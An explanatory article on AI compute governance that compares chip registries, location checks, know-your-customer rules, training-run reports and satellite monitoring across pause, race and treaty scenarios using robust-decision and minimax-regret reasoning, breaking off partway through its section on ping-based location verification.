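# Tracking AI chips and training runs: does it help in a pause, a race and a treaty?

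## Why AI chips can be counted and what is being tracked

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it needs. Developers train the most capable AI systems in data centers that hold tens of thousands of specialized processors. Governments and researchers have proposed tracking these processors through registers of their owners, checks on their location, identity checks on the customers who rent them, reports on the largest training jobs, and observation of data centers from outside. Parts of compute governance are already in place, but much of the rest has only been proposed. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, the United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments attach legal duties to models trained with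 more than a set amount of compute.

How useful the tools are depends on who uses them and against whom. A country that holds back alone needs different things from them than two rivals in a race do, or a group of states verifying an agreement they have signed. In all three situations, the tools could become less effective as algorithms need less computing power for the same result and developers spread training over many sites.

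### Compute, and how to measure it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A training run's compute is given as a total in FLOP, and a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second.

An AI chip is a processor that does many of these operations in parallel. The main examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell families, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship, cost about $34,000 at release. A chip of this class draws around 1,000 watts at full load, which Epoch AI compares to a countertop microwave running nonstop.

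AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them means little. Mixed stocks of chips are therefore usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

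H100-equivalents are calculated from chip specifications, and a chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory will perform below its rating. How misleading the unit is depends on the job. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity in plain 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that also includes memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times. H100-equivalents are a fair guide to who has a lot of hardware and who has little, but a poor one for close comparisons.

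Training a model takes far more of these chips than running one copy of it. In training, a developer passes a large body of data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Running the finished model, called inference, means applying those weights to a user's request. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while an advanced training run needs tens of thousands. But so many copies run that together they use more compute than training does. The same paper cites Google's estimate that inference took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and an Nvidia estimate of 80% to 90%.

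Proposals for tracking mostly focus on training because it is rare, large in scale and limited to a few places, while running a model is common, small in scale and possible almost anywhere.

The compute of a training run follows from four quantities:

compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP per second) × share of peak achieved × time (seconds)

The third factor, utilization, is always well below one, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, 10,000 H100s with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second each could together do about 10^19 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, they do about 4 × 10^18. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that adds up to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

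That was once a very large run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly sixteen times as much. The 10,000 chips in the example would have needed about four years to train Grok 4. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

An outsider can get the number of chips and their peak speed from sales records and specifications, but the formula also includes utilization and time, which are in the operator's logs. Someone who knows only that a company has 10,000 H100s can calculate that it did at most about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, the total at full utilization, but can't tell whether it trained anything. That ceiling also depends on the number format. The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second is roughly the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and halving the precision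 roughly doubles the speed.

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a policy institute, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, about 33% to longer runs and about 27% to faster chips. On those figures, about a third of the growth came from longer runs, which a list of hardware would not show.

### Why policy turned to hardware

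In 2020, researchers at OpenAI observed that chips consist of physical materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". An essay in Asterisk later used this line to argue for a register of advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues built on the observation by systematically comparing compute with the other ingredients of AI, and with the finished model, on four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
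|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large clusters of AI chips can be detected because they use so much power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling, so the 10,000 chips in the worked example would draw about 13 megawatts. Buildings for such clusters can cover several football fields, and they need permits and grid connections.

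AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if need be by unplugging it from the network. A chip also has finite throughput, so two users cannot both use its full capacity at the same time. Algorithms and data have neither feature once somebody publishes them. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

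Chips can be quantified because they come in whole units with known specifications. Talent has no such units, and the available proxies, such as citation counts, favor older researchers and vary from field to field.

The ratings are judgments, and the paper acknowledges one source of bias. It focuses on deep learning, the most compute-hungry branch of AI, which tilts the analysis toward the conclusion that compute is important. The "high" rating for quantifiability also fits hardware better than its use. A satellite can find a data center, but it can't show which model is training inside, and most data centers host ordinary computing as well. Some dangerous systems, such as narrow models for military use, may also need so little compute that hardware controls would miss them. A government that can see and withhold computing power also gains considerable power over its own citizens and companies,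 which is why Sastry and colleagues want small-scale computing excluded entirely.

The paper argues that rules on use, which govern most products, are not enough for AI because use is too hard to detect. A copy of a model runs on little hardware, thieves can steal weights that developers never released, and some harms can spread far beyond the place where the model runs, as when someone shares a design for a pathogen. The argument seems sound for the worst harms but overstated for everyday ones, where the user is usually a company that is easy to find. It supports tracking hardware in addition to regulating use, which is also how the paper presents it.

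### From the lithography machine to the data center

In practice, AI chips can be counted mainly because their supply chain is concentrated. A chip passes through a handful of firms before it enters service, and several steps have one dominant supplier.

The chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use lasers to vaporize droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, producing light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Its share of the whole lithography market, including older techniques, is about 90% according to Sterling and Vifflin (2026), in *Chip machine maker ASML booms amid supply crunch*, and about 83% according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. ASML shipped 48 EUV systems in 2025, few enough to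 list on one page.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, then send the designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for fabrication. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication capacity. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory that sit beside it and are the most expensive part of the finished product. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. Packaging then joins the processor and memory on a common base, using a technique TSMC calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI describes TSMC's control of CoWoS capacity as essentially complete.

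Some of these steps are better places to count than others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four big American designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of advanced logic output. Most of an advanced fabrication line's output is therefore not destined for AI data centers. An inspector would have far less to sort through at a CoWoS line, where nearly all the output is AI chips or similar products.

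Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into servers, often eight to a machine. More firms are involved in this step than in earlier ones, and the chips start to disperse here. They are concentrated again in data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

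China is the large exception to this. Huawei's Ascend chips, which made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain that developed after US export controls cut the company off from TSMC. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has shown that older lithography machines can produce 7-nanometer chips, though they need up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV machines. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that CXMT, already the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory chips, plans to expand into high-bandwidth memory. The volumes are still modest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site. But within China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power, at least in rated speed, according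 to Epoch AI. The United States and its allies can count the chips that pass through their own firms, but they would need China's help or spies to count the chips that China makes for itself.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce an AI agreement, concludes that monitoring all new chip production is feasible because so few plants exist, and that in the worst case the parties could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a secret plant for frontier chips is not feasible today because of its size and complexity. They assess only technical feasibility and leave aside questions of sovereignty, which are most of the difficulty.

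AI chips can be counted, but the public totals are estimates inferred from company revenues, prices and press reports. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. For most of the estimates in Epoch AI's database, the high end of the range is twice the low end. The computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, so chips from the last two years make up a large majority of total capacity. If that pace held, a register that opened tomorrow and recorded only new chips would cover most of the world's AI compute within about two years.

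### Five tools and five questions

An authority with a full list of chip owners might still not know where each chip is, who is using it or what it is being used for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Colossus 1, the largest data center on record in late 2024, belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival, as its user. Moving a restricted chip into China is smuggling, while renting the same chip to a Chinese customer from a data center abroad is generally legal under US export controls, according to Epoch AI, subject to sanctions lists and limits on end use. Each of the five tracking tools covers different information about the chips and their use.

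- Who owns the chips? A chip registry is a record of each AI chip's serial number, owner and place, which the keeper updates whenever someone sells, moves or scraps the chip.
- Where are they? Location verification covers any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner or its export license says it is.
- Who rents them? A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which borrows its name from banking, obliges cloud companies to establish who is renting their computers and, in some versions, to report certain uses.
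- What do they train? A training-run report is a developer's notice to an authority that it is training, or has trained, a model above a compute threshold, the amount at which the legal duty begins.
- What has nobody declared? Satellite and energy monitoring looks for the cooling equipment and power draw of data centers that their operators have not reported, and it is the only one of the five that needs no cooperation from the operator.

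## How a policy is tested against several futures

A government that wants to track AI chips has to start years before it knows how it will use the information. It needs laws, staff and records, and by the time these exist the country may be pausing alone, racing a rival or enforcing a treaty. Nobody has reliable odds for these outcomes. Specialists call this deep uncertainty. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a paper on climate policy, defines it as a situation where the people with a stake in a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how the system works and which numbers describe it.

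Robustness screening is a way to choose a policy under deep uncertainty. The analyst starts with a policy and checks whether it would help, do nothing or do harm in each of several possible futures. The usual approach is to forecast the future and then pick the best policy for it.

### Robust Decision Making

The most developed version of this idea is Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method from RAND, an American research institute that has long worked on defense planning. RDM grew out of an argument about computer simulations of combat. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands and a British fleet set sail, skeptics at RAND challenged the modelers there to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modelers declined, saying their simulations were for insight. RDM's developers later decided that prediction was the wrong test, and that a simulation that couldn't predict the war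 might still have helped the British choose which forces to bring.

An RDM study starts with a proposed plan and a list of everything the analysts are unsure about. They run a computer model of the plan hundreds to thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*). Then they search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure. They might find, for example, that a city's water plan fails whenever demand grows quickly and rainfall drops. They amend the plan to address that weakness, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a response to it, and run the model again.

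RAND researchers used the method early on in a dispute about climate policy, comparing a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. They generated 1,611 futures from their model's thirty uncertain inputs. All the futures matched the historical record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining the tax and subsidy was the robust choice, and people could accept that result without first agreeing on a forecast. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) uses RDM to plan a mix of munitions. That problem is closer to chip tracking because the buyer has to commit before knowing what the opponent will do.

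People have recommended RDM for AI governance, but nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of an AI policy. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues for RDM without running a model. He warns that "predict-then-act" planning fails when the parties can't agree on a forecast and do nothing, or when they trust the forecast and have no plan if it turns out wrong. He proposes a public registry of scenarios in which AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file in advance what they would do in each one.

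One reason may be that the models would be poor. A water agency can check its model against decades of rainfall, but there is no such record for a race between two superpowers to build advanced AI. If a model relies on a bad guess about how Beijing would react, running it a thousand times would make the results look precise without making them more accurate. For now, the practical option is to work through a few well-chosen futures by hand.

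Barnett and Scher (2025) do something like this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think the current course of AI development will probably end in catastrophe. They consider four scenarios: a coordinated global halt, an American national project to win the race, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. In every scenario except light regulation, one of their priority questions is how governments can monitor the compute they know about.

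Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare a non-proliferation regime, verified limits on development, and an international monopoly. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible, but that a variety of policies would be beneficial under all three. Since all three are forms of international order, a policy that helps in each of them could still do badly in an open race.

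### Three political futures and two technical changes

The political futures that matter most for tracking differ in who is holding back and who has agreed to let others check.

In unilateral restraint, or a pause, one company or country slows or stops its most advanced AI development while its rivals are free to continue. The rivals have no obligation to tell it what they are doing.

In a race, the United States and China each try to develop advanced AI first, and neither accepts limits. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes such a race to the belief that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Each side then has reason to hide its own computing power and find out about the other's.

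In a verified agreement, or treaty, states have accepted limits on AI development and a way to check that others comply. Scher and Thiergart (2024) study this case in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assuming that the governments involved strongly want the agreement to work but that anyone who cheats will have the resources of a state. A treaty may be the least likely of the three futures, since Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It still belongs in the test because a policy that would help a great deal in an unlikely future can be worth adopting.

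One future can turn into another. For instance, a race might end in a treaty, or a country that pauses alone might resume development. The three futures don't specify how dangerous advanced AI will be, so people who disagree about the danger can use the same futures, though they will score the outcomes differently.

Two technical changes could occur in any of these futures. One is better algorithmic efficiency, which lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. Smaller stocks of chips then matter, and a capable model can fall below a compute threshold. The other is decentralized training, in which a developer trains one model on chips at several distant sites joined by ordinary or long-distance networks, so a large training run no longer needs a large building. Scher and Thiergart name both among the core difficulties of verification, and warn that several sites with perhaps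 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together.

Each political future could include neither, either or both of these changes, which makes twelve combinations. With five tracking tools, there are sixty cases, few enough to reason about without a computer.

### Four questions for each tool

Information about chips is useful only if it would change someone's decision. If a government plans to build data centers as fast as it can whatever its rival does, it gains little from learning that the rival has 100,000 chips rather than 50,000. Under a treaty with a limit of 60,000 chips, the same count would show whether the rival had broken the agreement.

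For each future, we check whether the conditions a tool needs would hold. It may depend on honest records, access to buildings, a foreign government's cooperation or technology that doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used, although physical inspections can often take their place. A treaty could give inspectors the right to enter a rival's data centers, but they wouldn't have that access in a race.

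Tracking costs money, can expose trade secrets and gives governments more power over companies and citizens. It could also worsen a race, for example if one side learns how many chips the other has and builds faster in response.

Tools usually fail gradually, so it helps to identify in advance the point at which they stop working. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of the earlier ninety-day example. Half as many chips, 5,000 H100s, could do the same run in six months. Once that many are missing from the count, inspectors can no longer use the registry to rule out a secret run of that size. They can track the number of missing chips and change their approach before it reaches 5,000.

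### Measuring regret

The answers to these questions will often point in different directions, with a tool helping in one future and hurting in another. One way to weigh them is by regret, which is how much worse a choice does in a given future than the best choice for that future:

regret of a choice in a future = best score available in that future − score of the choice

Under minimax regret, a decision-maker picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. A simpler rule, max-min, is to pick the option with the best worst-case score. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes max-min as often too conservative. Someone who looks only at the worst score can give up a large gain in one future to avoid a small loss in another.

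Suppose a government has to decide whether to build a tracking system now or wait. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic. Higher scores are better, and a negative score means net harm.

| | Pause | Race | Treaty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now: score | 2 | 1 | 8 | |
| Wait: score | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Build now: regret | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait: regret | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

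Building now scores 8 under a treaty because the chip records that inspectors need would already exist. Waiting scores 1 because the government would have to start from nothing. Building is the better choice by this test because its largest regret is 1, compared with 7 for waiting.

Now suppose that tracking makes the race worse, and building now scores −6 there. Waiting still scores 2, so the regret from building rises to 8. The largest regret from waiting is still 7, so the choice switches to waiting. The two options tie if building scores −5 in the race. A government that accepted the other numbers would only need to know whether building would score above or below −5, not the exact score.

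The choice of rule matters too. Even with the −6, building now averages about 1.3 across the three futures, compared with 1 for waiting, so someone who thought the futures equally likely and went by the average would still build. If a pause and a treaty are equally likely, building has the higher expected score as long as the chance of a race is below 36%. Minimax regret seems better when a mistake could be impossible to undo, and the average seems better for ordinary spending.

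### What "robust" can mean

People who call a policy robust may mean that it helps in every future, that it harms in none, or that it keeps an option open. Few policies meet the first standard, which requires the country to be better off with the policy than without it in every future. The second allows a policy to be useless in some futures as long as it never makes things worse. Building now fails the second standard in the first version of the example, because in a race it does one point worse than waiting. It still comes out best on regret, because that loss is small compared with its gains in other futures.

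A policy may bring no benefit today but still have option value, meaning that it allows a government to do something later that it otherwise couldn't. This value depends on how likely the government is to want the option, and on whether the chance to secure it would disappear if the government waited. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They point out that a government can build the switch without using it, and without agreeing with them about the danger.

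Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think a treaty against frontier AI development would be a bad idea, but they still want governments to start collecting information about advanced models now, because hiring experts and setting up secure reporting takes years. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Frelinger and Mueller also want to maximize decision-makers' long-run options, and their strategy is neither to win the race nor to slow it.

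Support from people with such different goals counts in favor of early preparation. But all of them write mainly for American or European governments, and a rival could see the same preparations as a threat.

The example can include a third choice, preparation, in which the government passes the laws and designs the register but doesn't switch it on. Suppose preparing scores 1 in a pause, 1 in a race and 5 under a treaty. Its largest regret is then 3. If tracking worsens the race, that is smaller than the largest regret for either building now or waiting. This assumes the government could finish the system in time. If it couldn't, and preparing scored only 1 under a treaty, the largest regret for preparing would be 7, the same as for waiting.

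Options can also be hard to give up. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to undo than people expect, and use this to argue against regulating too early. A chip registry will also be hard to close, because the agency that runs it will have staff, a budget and probably new uses for the data.

### Who chooses the futures and the scores?

One objection is that whoever chooses the futures and the scores also chooses the answer. In the example, changing one number did reverse the decision. Barnett and Scher's ratings are open to the same objection. They rate the halt they favor as low on three of four major risks, and every alternative as high on at least one. They say these ratings are their own analysis, and someone more worried about a world authority abusing its power would rate the halt differently.

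Adding an option can change which existing option has the smallest maximum regret, even if the existing options' scores stay the same. For example, a crash program to win the race could be added to the original options, scoring 12 in a race and −10 in the other two futures. Its largest regret is 18, so minimax regret would rule it out. But it raises the best available score in a race from 2 to 12. The largest regret from building now becomes 11 and the largest from waiting becomes 10, so waiting becomes the minimax-regret choice.

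The objection is right that a screening can't prove that a policy is best, but a screening can show which assumptions the choice depends on. In the two-option example, the flip depends on how the 8 points of damage that tracking does in a race compare with the 7 points of benefit it brings under a treaty. The pause hardly matters, because only 2 points are at stake there. Officials who disagree about the value of tracking in a pause can leave that argument aside, but they need to work out how a rival would react to the tracking system and how much sooner inspectors could start work if the records already existed.

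## Chip registries and the count of who owns what

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip, replacing today's estimates. No government appears to run one yet. Koopmanschap and Barten list registries among the measures researchers have proposed for a future agreement. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, includes draft text for a simpler notification duty under US export rules.

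### One chip's record

A chip's registry entry could begin at the packaging plant. Chip designers already give most of their products serial numbers. A registry's identifiers should be hard to remove or copy, and readable by software. A secret cryptographic key built into the processor would meet these requirements. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the registry checks the signature. A fake chip with a copied label would fail this test. The registry would have to identify chips without such a key by their serial numbers.

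After that, someone has to report each change in the chip's life, and each report gives a cheat an opportunity.

| Event | Who reports it | What a cheat might claim |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging and testing | Packaging plant and chip designer | A working chip is defective |
| First sale | Seller and buyer | A shell company is the real buyer |
| Installation | Data center operator | The chip is at a site it never reached |
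| Resale | Seller and buyer | A sale took place when it didn't |
| Failure | Owner | A working chip has broken |
| Disposal | Owner and recycler | A chip still in use has gone to scrap |

Both sides have to confirm a sale because otherwise a seller could name an unsuspecting company as the buyer and keep the chip. The seller stays responsible until the buyer confirms. When a company opens an account, the registry would also check who controls it. A chip may change hands several times before anyone switches it on, since the first buyer is often the firm that assembles the server. Ownership can be unclear even once the chip is in use. Epoch AI points out that technology companies and outside investors jointly own some data centers, so the rules would need to make one party answerable for each chip.

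Reports that a chip has failed or been disposed of should be treated with the most suspicion, because the registry stops looking for the chip once it accepts one. Inspectors could ask to see the dead chip, or a licensed recycler could confirm that it was destroyed. When a chip goes to a small buyer, such as a university lab, the registry could stop tracking it but keep the order number in case the chip later turns up in a large cluster.

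A refundable deposit would give owners a reason to keep their entries current. Suppose the designer deposits 5% of the chip's price, and the registry pays the money out over five years to whoever can show that they hold the chip. On a $34,000 chip, the deposit is $1,700, so the holder would receive $340 a year. The registry would know to look for chips whose payments went unclaimed. An honest company would probably correct its records to collect the payments, but a smuggler with a good profit margin would forgo them.

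### How many entries to check

Inspectors can't visit every chip, but they can check a random sample against the register:

chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − share of entries that are false)^(number of checks)

If 1% of entries are false, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a true one. The chance that 300 checks all miss the false entries is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. 300 checks work about as well for a register of 20 million chips as for one of one million. For other shares of false entries, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one is roughly three divided by the share.

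However, 1% of 20 million chips is 200,000, and the ninety-day training run in the earlier example needed only 10,000. If 10,000 entries out of 20 million are false, 300 checks have just a 14% chance of finding one. A 95% chance takes about 6,000 checks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a frontier data center needs so many chips. That seems right if auditors check thousands of chips. If they can narrow the search to three million chips by concentrating on riskier owners, about 900 checks will do.

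The sample also has to be random across the whole register. Suppose the chips are spread evenly over 100 data centers and one of these is empty, so all of its entries are false. Auditors who visit three sites and check 100 chips at each have only a 3% chance of choosing the empty site. If they instead draw 300 chips at random from the whole register, they will have to visit about 95 of the 100 sites. Remote checks of the chips' signatures would save much of this travel, but a signature doesn't prove where a chip is, so auditors would need separate signals to establish location.

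One false entry isn't proof of cheating. If honest mistakes affect 0.5% of entries, inspectors who check 300 will find one or two on average, and they need to follow these up to see whether there is a pattern. Inspectors also can't find a chip that nobody entered by sampling the register.

### What outsiders can already count

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or about 78%, to an owning company. What they call chips are probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI estimates that Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world total, which also implies a total of about 20 million. Of the 4.5 million untraced chips, 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the unexplained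 part to around a million. Outsiders know much less about where the chips are, since Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total.

Epoch AI's breakdown by owner stops at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If total sales have kept growing about 2.5 times a year, the world had roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Epoch AI has also begun to estimate where chips end up, and it finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Its earlier count found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, but that count left out smuggled chips and covered who owned the chips, not where they were.

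These estimates can contain large errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction to a double count of Oracle's Nvidia chips, which had been included under both Oracle and "Other". The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents to the world total, roughly the number that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained. A registry that listed each chip once would avoid double counting. It would also record disposals, which Epoch AI doesn't subtract from its totals.

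Use is harder to estimate than ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, almost all of them rented. A registry of owners would list these under cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The estimate for Google DeepMind is between 1 million and 2.5 million. The range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers, and a registry wouldn't show that either.

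### Chips that a new registry would miss

Even if a registry that recorded only new chips covered most of the world's AI compute within two years, the old chips would remain unregistered. A high percentage can be misleading when the worry is a training run of a fixed size. If one in a thousand of today's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents stayed off the register, those 40,000 would be enough for four of the ninety-day runs at once.

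Most existing chips would be easy to add to the registry. The five big American owners could upload their inventories, which the registry could compare with the designers' sales records. Owners who refused could lose the right to buy new chips. Chips that have passed through resellers, small cloud companies and smugglers would be difficult to add. Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to declare most of their existing chips on joining an agreement, after which inspectors would search for the rest. If the parties track all new production, that search has to succeed only once. Age also helps, because old chips need more power and space than new ones for the same work.

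Chips from outside the usual supply chain are a lasting problem. Belfield assumes that the latest AI chips are all made in the countries in his agreement, which leaves out Huawei's. Outsiders can't estimate who owns Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) assigns all of them to Chinese customers as a group.

Smuggled chips would start out in a registry and then disappear from it. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024, though the figure is very uncertain. A registry might not help recover such chips, but it would show which company last reported having them.

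### Who would keep the register?

The simplest design is a national register. Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis studied the idea and proposed assigning it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Registering new chips looked easy because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, and most other designers rented out their chips instead of selling them. The list of sellers may be growing, since Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Broadcom planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

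Tracking chips abroad would be much harder. To require reports of sales between foreign companies, the US would have to greatly expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose their American suppliers. Convergence Analysis expects US allies to object to the expansion as overreach.

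Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would share the work among the United States and its allies. It borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on inspections, and has four phases:

1. Chips get unique identifiers, and at least six companies report transfers to a registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. A chain of custody makes the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, and auditors check suppliers at random.
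3. New chips need built-in security features, which could include location verification.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries that don't meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency.

The six companies would cover much of the supply, but they don't include AMD or Oracle, which is one of the five largest American owners of AI chips. TSMC's reports could fill part of the gap because TSMC also makes chips for AMD.

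Belfield thinks the threat in the fourth phase would work because AI chips go out of date quickly, so a country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and homegrown alternatives, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. In 2024 he judged that diversion was fairly small. A year later, CNAS concluded that smuggling had probably reached a scale that significantly undermined US controls. Both could be right, since 100,000 chips are a small share of the world's stock but plenty for a large training run.

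A third possibility is an independent international body that collects reports directly from companies and relies on member states to punish false ones. It is the most likely of the three to get Chinese data, because China has no reason to report to BIS and Belfield expects that his agency would probably consist of US allies without China. But it needs the most political agreement before it can open. A compromise could follow nuclear accounting, in which governments keep their own records of nuclear material and report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If countries used a common format for chip records, a country could start a national register now and share its records later.

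### Secrets, money and security

Companies may object that the register would reveal trade secrets, such as how much a developer is about to expand. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for a similar reason. He would limit inspections to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen chips or racks. The register itself doesn't need to record what a chip is computing. Epoch AI already publishes rough totals for the biggest owners, so those owners would lose less secrecy than smaller companies would.

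The cost should be manageable if the register covers only advanced AI chips, which Belfield puts at less than one in 400,000 of all chips. Paying for enforcement is harder. Convergence Analysis describes BIS as severely underfunded, and points out that a president can order it to create a register but usually can't give it more money without Congress. A 0.1% fee on new chips could help, raising $34 million for every million chips sold at $34,000 each, though Congress would probably have to approve that too. Without the money, BIS might end up with a database that nobody checks and that does little to deter smugglers.

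A complete register would also be a valuable target for spies. A rival would learn from it how much hardware each company owns, and thieves or saboteurs could use it to find the chips. It would be safer to publish only each company's total and keep addresses and serial numbers in a separate, restricted database. Some supporters would make the whole register public, pointing out that the IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear power reactors. But publishing the locations of AI chips is riskier, because a server full of them fits in a van, while a reactor is hard to hide and impossible to carry away.

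## Checking where exported chips are

A register holds only what owners report, so a smuggler can falsely report that chips are still in Malaysia. Location verification tests such claims. Interest in it comes mainly from export control. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS cannot reliably tell where chips end up after the first export. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) likens the idea to Apple's Find My service for lost phones. For chips in a data center, though, the leading proposal is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message.

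### From delay to distance

Ping-based location verification puts a clock on the signature check that a registry could use to identify a chip:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number to sign and starts the clock.
2. The server stops the clock when the signed reply arrives. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

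greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip delay ÷ 2

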